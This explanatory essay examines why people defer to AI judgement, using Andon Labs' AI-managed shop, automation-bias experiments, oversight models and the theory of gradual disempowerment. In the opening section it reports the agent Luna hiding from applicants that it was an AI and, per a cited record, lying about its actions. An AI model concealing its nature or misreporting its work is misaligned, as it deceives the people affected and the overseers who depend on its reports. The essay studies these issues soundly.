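An AI has managed human staff at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI agents fail. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email or a payment card. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Co-founder Axel Backlund told Good Morning America in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that the company wants to understand how AI models behave in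 situations it expects to become common.

Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It advertised jobs on the website Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and made some offers after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role".

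Applicants who didn't know Luna was an AI could neither accept nor reject an AI manager, unlike the people Anna AI interviewed in the Philippines. Luna's explanation also assumed that people would rather have a human boss, but the shop could have tested this by stating in the advertisement that the manager was an AI.

Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop. Fortune (2026) reports that they are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company says that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

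Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of its AI agent, Luna, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, including on pricing and staff schedules, mostly without human input. When it runs into a broken tool or a strategic question, it asks "the Board". The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also changed the rules for staff after watching through a camera. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop. That record is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

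The staff depended on Luna even for routine sales. Customers normally order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, whose voice one customer described to NBC News (2026) as "too AI-y". When two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. It then took the doctors about two weeks to buy two mugs by email.

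A café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm with an AI agent called Mona shows more clearly what workers said to an AI manager. According to the company's anecdotes, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest things Mona had ordered. They were willing to work for an AI, but would not treat plainly unreasonable instructions as sensible.

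In August, Andon Market dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness only with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

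Lukas Petersson, the other co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. The Next Web quotes him but not the worker, who might have described the warnings differently. People at Andon Labs raised the question of dismissing the worker, pointed Luna to the relevant rules and approved its answer. The Next Web concludes that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt, though this seems less true of the hiring than of the dismissal.

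Andon Market is a company's demonstration with a handful of workers and no similar human-managed shop for comparison. Andon Labs also guaranteed the staff's pay, so they had less reason to fear Luna than most employees have to fear a boss. The worker who kept arriving late may have ignored the warnings because they came from an AI, or because for months nothing happened to anyone who ignored them. A human manager who never acted on a warning might have been ignored too.

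## Why people defer to a machine's judgement

People often defer to a machine's judgement even when it is wrong. Deferring differs from obeying a robot's order, which a person can do while thinking the order pointless. A recruiter who accepts a test score has received no order and could disagree with the score without disobeying anyone.

### Measuring deference

When the judgement is a number, researchers measure deference by weight on advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the machine's advice and then makes a final estimate:

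weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 52 has moved 12 of the 20 points towards the advice, so her score is 0.6. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The score is undefined if her first guess already matched the advice.

A high score can be reasonable. If the person's and the machine's errors are independent and neither's estimates tend to be too high or too low, the best weight to give the machine's estimate is *s*² / (*s*² + *m*²), where *s* and *m* are the typical sizes of the person's and the machine's errors. With equally large errors, the best weight is 0.5. If the machine's errors are half as large as the person's, it is 0.8, and a person who scores 0.6 relies on the machine too little.

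Researchers study harmful deference by deliberately giving people some wrong advice and measuring over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. They also need to measure the share of right recommendations that people follow, because someone who rejects all advice is as bad at telling good advice from bad as someone who accepts all of it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow a chatbot's right and wrong answers. In their first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the experiment, 238 of the participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give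 the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. These participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The drop of 14 percentage points is an average over all the puzzles with a wrong chatbot, including the nearly half on which participants didn't consult it. If access made no difference on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 per 100 consultations, and right advice increased it by about 46.

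### Missed problems and wrong advice

Psychologists have found this kind of deference in simulated cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simple flight simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and those who had only the flight instruments performed far better than those who also had the computer.

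Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they fail to respond to a problem the machine did not report, and a commission error when they take an action it wrongly recommended. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute both to people using the machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

An automated aid can itself cause people to miss problems. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA-funded study, gave people the same events with and without an aid. People without one did not show the same lapse, so the errors were not simply due to monitoring being dull. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails, and experimenters usually make it fail more often than a manufacturer would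 tolerate.

### Saved effort

Accepting an answer takes less work than checking it. If people defer mainly to save effort, those who enjoy thinking hard should defer less. Shaw and Nave found that such people consulted the chatbot less often but, once they had, were not reliably less likely to follow its answers. The wish to save effort may therefore better explain why people consult a machine than why they accept its answers.

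Participants with more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow those answers. The researchers measured these traits and did not assign them, so other differences between the participants could explain these results.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This improved performance and may have reduced deference somewhat, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. If people deferred only to avoid effort, the money should have had a stronger effect. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of a machine's answer "cognitive surrender", but note that it can be the best policy when the machine is statistically better than the person.

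### A record of past success

An operator who has seen a machine succeed many times has good reason to check it less. But a short record of success is weak evidence of how often the machine fails. If a machine is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, about 36% of new operators would see no error in their first 20 cases. Even an operator who checks every case and catches every error would find only one error per 20 checks, on average.

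People may also follow a machine that has just failed in front of them. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and guided about half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, including those who had seen it fail minutes earlier.

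In further trials, people stopped following the robot only if it made mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. These results seem to contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants avoided a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. However, Dietvorst's participants could calmly choose a human forecaster instead, while the people following the robot were in a smoky corridor and had to act at once. The people in the corridor may also have thought that a robot could be bad at finding a meeting room but good at finding an exit.

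The researchers suggested other explanations too. Participants may have realised there was no real fire, followed the robot out of politeness, or assumed they had to follow it to complete the experiment. If so, they were going along with the researchers, much like some of the people who obeyed robots' orders in other laboratories.

### Time pressure

The evacuation experiment cannot show how much the urgency mattered, because the robot's instructions and the alarm came together. Shaw and Nave's second experiment isolated time pressure by giving some participants a deadline. Correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while wrong answers lowered accuracy with or without a deadline.

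People can therefore over-rely on a machine without a deadline. Participants in the first experiment had none and still followed four out of five wrong answers. A deadline does make a good machine more useful, so people may consult it more and encounter more of its mistakes. At work, the time pressure often comes from the number of cases. An official with five minutes for each file cannot check a recommendation based on evidence that would take an hour to read, however sceptical she is.

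### The cost of justifying an override

An operator who approves a wrong recommendation can point out that the machine made it, but if she overrides a right one, the mistake is hers alone. Suppose a mistaken override brings her *k* times as much trouble, in blame or paperwork, as a mistaken approval. It is then in her interest to override only when she thinks the probability that the machine is wrong is above *k* / (*k* + 1). If *k* is 3, the threshold is 75%, so she will approve a recommendation that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong.

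The experimental evidence for this cause is indirect. Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. This made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The experiment concerned accountability for performance in general. It did not make overriding harder than approving, as an employer does by demanding a written reason for every override but none for an approval.

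### Fluent answers

The aid in the flight simulator gave brief prompts, but a language model can give several paragraphs of reasons. Its prose is usually as polished when it is wrong as when it is right, so readers who judge an answer partly by how well it is written lose the sign of a possible mistake that a colleague's hesitation might have given them.

Some of Shaw and Nave's results are consistent with this. Participants with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly with the number of wrong answers they received. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluency probably contributed, but they could not measure its effect because their chatbot always gave a short explanation. An experiment could measure it by giving all participants the same wrong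 answers and giving only half of the participants fluent reasons for them.

### Leaders who trust AI above themselves

One might expect experienced people to defer less. In August 2026 Charter, a US company that studies work, surveyed about 5,000 American office workers who used AI in their jobs at firms with at least 100 employees. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026), relaying a report by Axios, gives these results:

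| Group | Number surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 503 | 32.8% |
| Middle managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Other staff | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Leaders (including vice-presidents, owners and founders) and middle managers were each about twice as likely as other staff to trust AI more than themselves. The gap between these two groups could easily be chance. Brian Elliott, one of the researchers, told Axios that leaders have to answer many questions immediately. According to the Turkish newspaper Sabah (2026), he added that AI lets them appear quick and confident without knowing all the details.

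Leaders may trust AI more than themselves because they are under pressure to answer quickly, but they also decide matters outside their own expertise, where that trust may be reasonable. A payroll clerk who asks AI about payroll is better able to notice a mistake. The survey covered only people who already used AI, so it does not show that a third of all US leaders feel this way. It also recorded only what leaders said about their trust, not whether they follow AI's advice when they disagree with it.

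Two surveys with commercial interests behind them make the evidence on deference less clear. In a survey of 200 business leaders reported by Futurism, 140 said they had second-guessed their own ideas when AI disagreed. This is a weaker claim than trusting AI more, since people may second-guess an idea and still keep it. In a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS, reported in Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026), three-quarters trusted generative AI but only 66% trusted AI agents, which can act on their own. Managers may be more willing to take AI's advice than to let it act.

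### Authority in 1.5 million conversations

Advice about a marriage or a career usually has no known correct answer, so researchers cannot easily plant errors in it. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signs of deference in about 1.5 million real consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from the University of Toronto, ACS Research Group and Anthropic, which makes Claude. One version of Claude filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger version rated the remaining 110,233.

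One of the ratings was for authority projection, where a user explicitly places the AI above herself. Telling Claude "you know better than me" counts, but following its suggestions without question or repeatedly asking it what to do does not. In severe cases, users treated Claude as a master, parent or divine authority.

Anthropic puts severe authority projection at about one in 3,900 conversations and mild cases at about one in 175. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, about 26,000 would be severe cases. Moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, at about one in 8,500, which is odd for a scale of increasing severity and suggests that the severe category also included other kinds of conversation. Some of the conversations involved role play. In others, the roles were reversed, with users telling Claude to call them "Master".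 Reversed roles were the second most common type when Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations flagged for authority projection.

Deference without such declarations was much more common. In 13,172 conversations, about 24 times the 539, users handed Claude decisions or actions that involved their values to at least a moderate degree, for example by asking what to text a partner and accepting the script. Most people who let a chatbot decide such things apparently do so without calling it an authority.

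To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They examined the risks that Claude would distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for her, or take over decisions that depend on her values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These ratings do not cover authority projection.

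The ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, often because they regretted doing so. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, perhaps because they had not discovered the mistake. A company that trains its chatbot on immediate ratings could therefore reward advice that people later regret. However, few users rate their conversations, and those who do may have unusually strong opinions.

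The rates depend on how well Claude judges such conversations. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones on 50 conversations, with seven ratings for each. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. The second figure is easy to achieve on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to show much about Claude's accuracy on something that happens once in 3,900. If Claude wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 3,900 as severe, it would produce the reported rate even if there were no real cases.

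Other errors lower the study's estimates instead. The filter removed about 9% of the conversations that a full analysis would have flagged for authority projection or related warning signs such as emotional dependence. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user came back every day for instructions. The study is better evidence that extreme deference occurs, and of what it looks like, than of exactly how common it is.

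### When a human check makes decisions worse

Organisations often have a person review a machine's decisions. Suppose that a machine is right 95% of the time, and that its reviewer catches 30% of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions. Suppose also that each decision is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong one always makes it right. Out of 10,000 decisions, the results are these:

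| | Number | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine was right | 9,500 | 9,025 | 475 |
| Machine was wrong | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| All decisions | 10,000 | 9,175 | 825 |

Review lowers accuracy from 95% to 91.75%, because the reviewer corrects 150 errors but adds 475. She is six times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one, but there are 19 times as many right decisions as wrong ones.

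To find when review helps, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. Accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This is higher than *a* when (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*, which means

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

For a machine that is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the wrong-override rate. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of correct decisions must catch more than 95% of errors. One who catches 30% of errors must wrongly override fewer than about 1.6% of correct decisions.

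The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. A reviewer must override wrong answers at more than 4 times the rate of right ones to improve on a machine that is right 80% of the time, and at more than 99 times the rate if the machine is right 99% of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. People with that record would improve on a machine only if it were right less than about 73% of the time. Even that figure is generous, because someone who rejects a wrong answer to a puzzle may replace it with another wrong one. The participants were solving puzzles with a chatbot's help, and professional reviewers may do better or worse. X-ray screeners, for example, cleared most false alarms but also dismissed about half of the correct ones.

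The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose the machine in the table clears patients as free of cancer, and wrongly clearing a patient does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan. The required ratio then falls from 19 to 1.9. The same reviewer now does more good than harm, because preventing 150 missed cancers matters more than ordering 475 unnecessary scans.

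A reviewer can also protect against a sudden failure. If a faulty update cut the machine's accuracy from 95% to 60%, a reviewer with the same rates would raise it to 69%, and the rise in overrides could alert the organisation to the fault. An organisation may accept slightly lower accuracy in normal times for this protection. Review can also give the people being judged a hearing and someone to complain to. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' survey valued review about equally whether the system made many errors or few.

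A reviewer who has watched a machine succeed for years may become less likely to notice when it fails. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on endoscopy, the examination of the inside of the body with a camera, suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. This would weaken a skill that hospitals need if they count on doctors to catch the software's errors.

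## How authority passes to machines step by step

An organisation can give up most of its control over a decision without anyone choosing to. A benefits office, for example, might buy software that recommends whether to approve each claim. An official still signs every decision, and no rule takes away her right to do so, but after some years her signature may be all she contributes. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) explains that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, even though the machine holds no official post.

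### From advice to dependence

In the benefits office, the change might take six steps:

1. The software gives advice, and the advice is usually good.
2. Officials rarely override it.
3. The office starts to require a written reason for each override.
4. Managers give each official more claims, so she has less time for each.
5. Officials lose the skill to decide a claim unaided.
6. Going back to the old way becomes expensive.

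Researchers have measured some of these steps separately. That each step leads to the next is mostly conjecture.

The second step is common but not inevitable. In 2014, Polish job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. But in a study by Huegli and colleagues, X-ray screeners dismissed about half of their software's correct alarms.

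A low override rate may mean that the software is right or that staff have stopped checking its recommendations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, suggest counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates as one measure of who is really in control, but they warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect her to reject. Software trained on past approvals can do something similar, because it learns to recommend whatever officials tend to sign. A boss may also deliberately let small matters go to encourage her staff, and save her vetoes for important ones.

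The third step probably makes officials more willing to approve recommendations they doubt, though the evidence is only indirect. Offices also have good reasons to ask officials to explain their overrides, since some are careless or biased.

In the fourth step, officials get less time to review each case, because agencies often buy the software to save time. An official who handles 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If her manager sees that she approves nearly every recommendation and gives her 120 claims a day, she has four minutes for each. Lack of time was one explanation for the low override rate in Poland.

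The best evidence on loss of skill comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so a drop of six percentage points in a few months is worrying. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop.

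People may lose some skills much faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. An official who reviews claims on a screen may likewise remember how to fill in the forms but forget how to spot inconsistencies in a claimant's story.

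In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) worries about "capacity dissolution", a broader loss in which people become unable to explain, challenge or repair the work a machine does for them, even as that work improves. The loss can build up because each successful delegation may remove another chance to practise supervising delegated work. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. It also accepts that much delegation is harmless. For example, few people can still navigate by the stars, but this has not left them worse governed.

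The cost of returning to human decisions affects choices long before anyone tries to return. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who lets a subordinate start a project without her approval and can stop it later, at a cost. She steps in only when the project's faults cost her more than stopping it would. If retraining officials and returning to manual decisions would cost the benefits office £2 million, a fault that costs £1.5 million doesn't justify the change. Even if the office can't return to manual decisions, it could still repair the software or buy a different product.

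### Why a careful overseer checks less

Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why the machine's influence can grow even if everyone behaves sensibly. A boss with formal authority can always reject a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows much less than he does and they want roughly the same things, she does best to approve it. He then has real authority, because he effectively controls the decision. Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, but the benefits software can take the subordinate's place.

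The overseer looks into a case and learns the best decision with probability *E*. If she succeeds, she decides for herself. The machine has an answer with probability *e*, and that answer suits her with probability *a*. If she has learned nothing, she approves the machine's answer, and if it has none either, there is no decision. A suitable decision is worth *B* to her, while an unsuitable one is worth nothing. If *g*(*E*) is the cost of her checking, her expected benefit is

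*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB* − *g*(*E*)

Without any checking, she would still get a suitable decision with probability *ea*, so learning the answer herself gains her only *B*(1 − *ea*) on average. She checks until the effort of checking a little more would outweigh that gain. The machine has real authority when she has learned nothing and it has an answer, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

If *B* is 1 and the cost of checking is *E*²/2, the marginal cost is *E*, so she chooses *E* = 1 − *ea*. The results for a mediocre machine and a good one are these:

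| | Mediocre machine (*e* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8) | Good machine (*e* = *a* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer learns the answer (*E*) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Machine has real authority | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Suitable decisions | 76.0% | 91.2% |
| Unsuitable decisions | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| No decision | 20.0% | 4.5% |
| Overseer's net benefit | 0.58 | 0.91 |

About 5% of the good machine's answers are unsuitable, compared with 20% of the mediocre machine's. Yet unsuitable decisions stay at around 4%, because the overseer lets through more than four times as many answers without knowing whether they are right. If she had kept checking as hard as before, unsuitable decisions would have fallen to 1.9%, but the extra checks would have reduced her net benefit from 0.91 to 0.78. She is clearly better off with the good machine. Claimants are much more likely to get a decision, but their risk of getting an unsuitable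 one is no lower.

This overseer has no automation bias and weighs benefits and drawbacks correctly. She keeps her formal authority throughout but still leaves 86% of decisions to the machine.

The model also covers the fourth and fifth steps. Suppose the overseer's caseload triples and the burden on her depends on her total effort. With the mediocre machine, she now learns the answer in 20% of cases instead of 60%. The machine's real authority doubles to 0.40, and unsuitable decisions double to 8%. Losing enough skill to make each check three times as burdensome would have the same effect. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, also raises the possibility that people's judgement gets worse as they have more to monitor.

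The most important assumption is that an unsuitable decision is no worse for the overseer than no decision. Aghion and Tirole point out that automatic approval depends on this kind of assumption. If an unsuitable decision instead costs her 2, twice what a suitable one is worth, she checks more in both cases, learning the answer 80% of the time with the mediocre machine and 19% with the good one. But unsuitable decisions now nearly double as the machine improves, from 2.0% to 3.8%. She would stop approving the mediocre machine's answers unseen if the cost were above 4, and the good machine's if it were above 19.

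The overseer also has to know how good the machine is, which she learns mainly by checking. She discovers an unsuitable answer in about one case in 17 with the mediocre machine but only about one in 216 with the good one, so she could take a long time to notice the good machine getting worse. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting a machine's authority continuously as evidence comes in. That would work best if the overseer kept checking enough cases to produce the evidence, even when the checks no longer seemed worthwhile.

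The model also assumes that she can find the best decision without the machine, but in practice the machine may choose which options she sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction and argues that a system which sets the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still approve every decision. An official who investigates thoroughly but considers only the three options on her screen has less control than *E* suggests.

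In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the subordinate chooses how hard to work, and he works less if his boss is likely to overrule him. A boss can therefore gain by taking on more than he can supervise closely. Software doesn't work harder when left alone, so the benefits office has no such reason to overload its officials. It has to worry about the officials' effort instead. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) warns that people who rely on AI may "fall asleep at the wheel". Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that wants to prevent this. Such an organisation is more likely to let the person decide and to invest less in making the AI reliable, because people make more effort when their judgement counts.

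### When reasonable delegations add up

If one benefits office hands its decisions to software, voters can still elect a government that changes the system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a great many delegations across society could remove that option, even if each made sense to whoever made it and no machine sought power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work in them, which protects people even when they aren't trying to influence the systems. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep most of them willing to cooperate, and any of them can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which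 depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. If a state were funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI for policing and administration, it might need its citizens even less.

Competition would push organisations to delegate more authority to machines. A company that has people review every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Officials who resist could lose influence to those who delegate more. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may act on an organisation's incentives more effectively than people do, including incentives that already harm the public.

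If AI took most people's jobs, a government could tax the profits and share them out. This would replace lost income but weaken people's influence over the government, because they would depend on it for money while it no longer depended on their work. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

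Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a similar outcome in terms of formal and real authority. People keep their votes and their right to decide, but power moves to automated systems, and institutions lose the capacity to take it back. In Sahoo's simulations, the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data about real institutions, so they are not forecasts.

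People have always delegated decisions to experts. Patients rely on doctors, and voters leave lawmaking to representatives. Yao argues that this works because of safeguards such as journalism, courts, opposition parties and the ability to replace the people in charge. On this view, the benefits office can safely delegate if people elsewhere still understand how to assess a claim and have the power to object. The danger is greater if every office uses the same software and nobody anywhere has assessed a claim for ten years.

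In a related objection, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation doesn't by itself lead to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights and the ability to replace the system. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to show that delegation erodes people's control and, separately, that people then lose every realistic way of regaining it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for other reasons, including their shared assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption.

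The early steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument have some support, since organisations do delegate to save money and the doctors in Poland may have lost skill within months. The oil states are an imperfect precedent for governments that need their citizens less. The permanent loss of human influence is much more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. A rise in that share would be less alarming if organisations kept the staff and skills to reverse those decisions.

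### Decisions that are hard to check

Some work from 2026 suggests that machine decisions look most legitimate where they are hardest to check, so people may object least where objections would be most useful. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people who defer on very difficult problems do so because they think the other party is more capable. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI has reduced the cost of producing plausible work faster than the cost of verifying it. A polished decision on a complicated claim may therefore impress an official who has no practical way to check it.

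*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) adds that officials face pressure to defer to a machine that is capable, or only appears to be, and that "deference in governing decisions is delegation by another name". The overseer in the model likewise gives up real authority whenever she cannot find the answer herself.

Officials and claimants can defer to a decision without considering it legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when nobody can give an understandable reason for them. Participants in a study by Woodruff and colleagues minded an unexplained credit score more than a red-light camera, which lends this argument some support.

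The two claims may be about different people. Being unable to check a decision gives an official a reason to approve it and a claimant a reason to resent it. If so, officials would readily approve hard-to-check decisions, which would cause trouble only when they reached the people they affected. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls a machine's borrowed legitimacy "dangerously fragile" where those people have no remedy. Lovén treats legitimacy as a shared stock that unverified AI work can deplete, which suggests that one office's careless decisions could make people doubt another's.

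Machines can also be easier to inspect than people. Software can log the information it used, the version that was running and the result. An investigator may be able to rerun a refused claim with only the claimant's age changed, whereas an official can't reliably say what she would have decided if the claimant had been 30 years younger. However, Lovén notes that current records often don't show which model, data or human choices produced a result. Even a complete log is useful only if somebody has the time and knowledge to read it.

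### England's exam grades in 2020

The strongest reply to the whole sequence is that governments do withdraw machines. England's reversal over exam grades took four days.

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had schools estimate the grade each student would have achieved and rank their students in every subject. For A-levels, the exams that most English students use to enter university, a statistical model then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, based mainly on the school's results in earlier years and its current students' past attainment. The model assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

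In larger classes, the teachers' estimated grades had no direct effect on the results. A brilliant student could therefore miss out on a top grade if few earlier students at her school had earned one. In very small classes, the model had too little data, so students got their teachers' estimates, which were usually more generous. Private schools have more small classes, so they tended to benefit.

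When students received their results on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested, and many lost university places. On 17 August the government gave every student the teachers' estimate, or the calculated grade if that was higher.

Several conditions made such a quick reversal possible. Most importantly, schools had already submitted a human judgement for every student, so an alternative was ready. Teachers still had the skill to make these judgements because the model had never replaced them before. Ministers and Ofqual could change the grades, and Scotland had just set a precedent by abandoning its own moderated results. Students knew roughly what their teachers had expected, and they all received their grades on the same morning, so they could protest together. A claimant who is refused benefits has no such estimate to compare the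 decision with, and no group of people refused at the same time to protest with.

Individual appeals played little part in the reversal. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them the same day. The reversal doesn't prove that the teachers were more accurate. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, which suggests that many of their estimates were too generous. Going back after only four days still left some universities with more qualified applicants than places.

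Governments have also withdrawn systems after years of use. Poland dropped its job-centre software in 2019, after a ruling by its constitutional court, and Australia abandoned Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. These cases attracted protests, lawsuits or press attention, so we can infer little from them about how often organisations withdraw faulty systems that get no such attention.

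England's grading model is a weak test of gradual transfer because it skipped most of the six steps. It went straight from a plan to deciding grades for a whole country, before anyone had time to depend on it. If the same model had set grades for ten years, schools might have stopped making their own estimates, and ministers who wanted to abandon it in August would have had nothing to replace it with.

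## Who answers when a machine's decision is wrong

Students in England knew whom to blame for their grades in 2020, and ministers could change the grades within days. Many people harmed by a machine's decision don't know whom to blame and have no one who can change the decision that quickly.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and bear consequences for it. It depends on four links:

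1. Someone identifiable made the decision or was in charge of it.
2. That person knew, or could have known, that it might be wrong.
3. That person could have acted otherwise.
4. Somebody else can make that person explain the decision and repair the harm.

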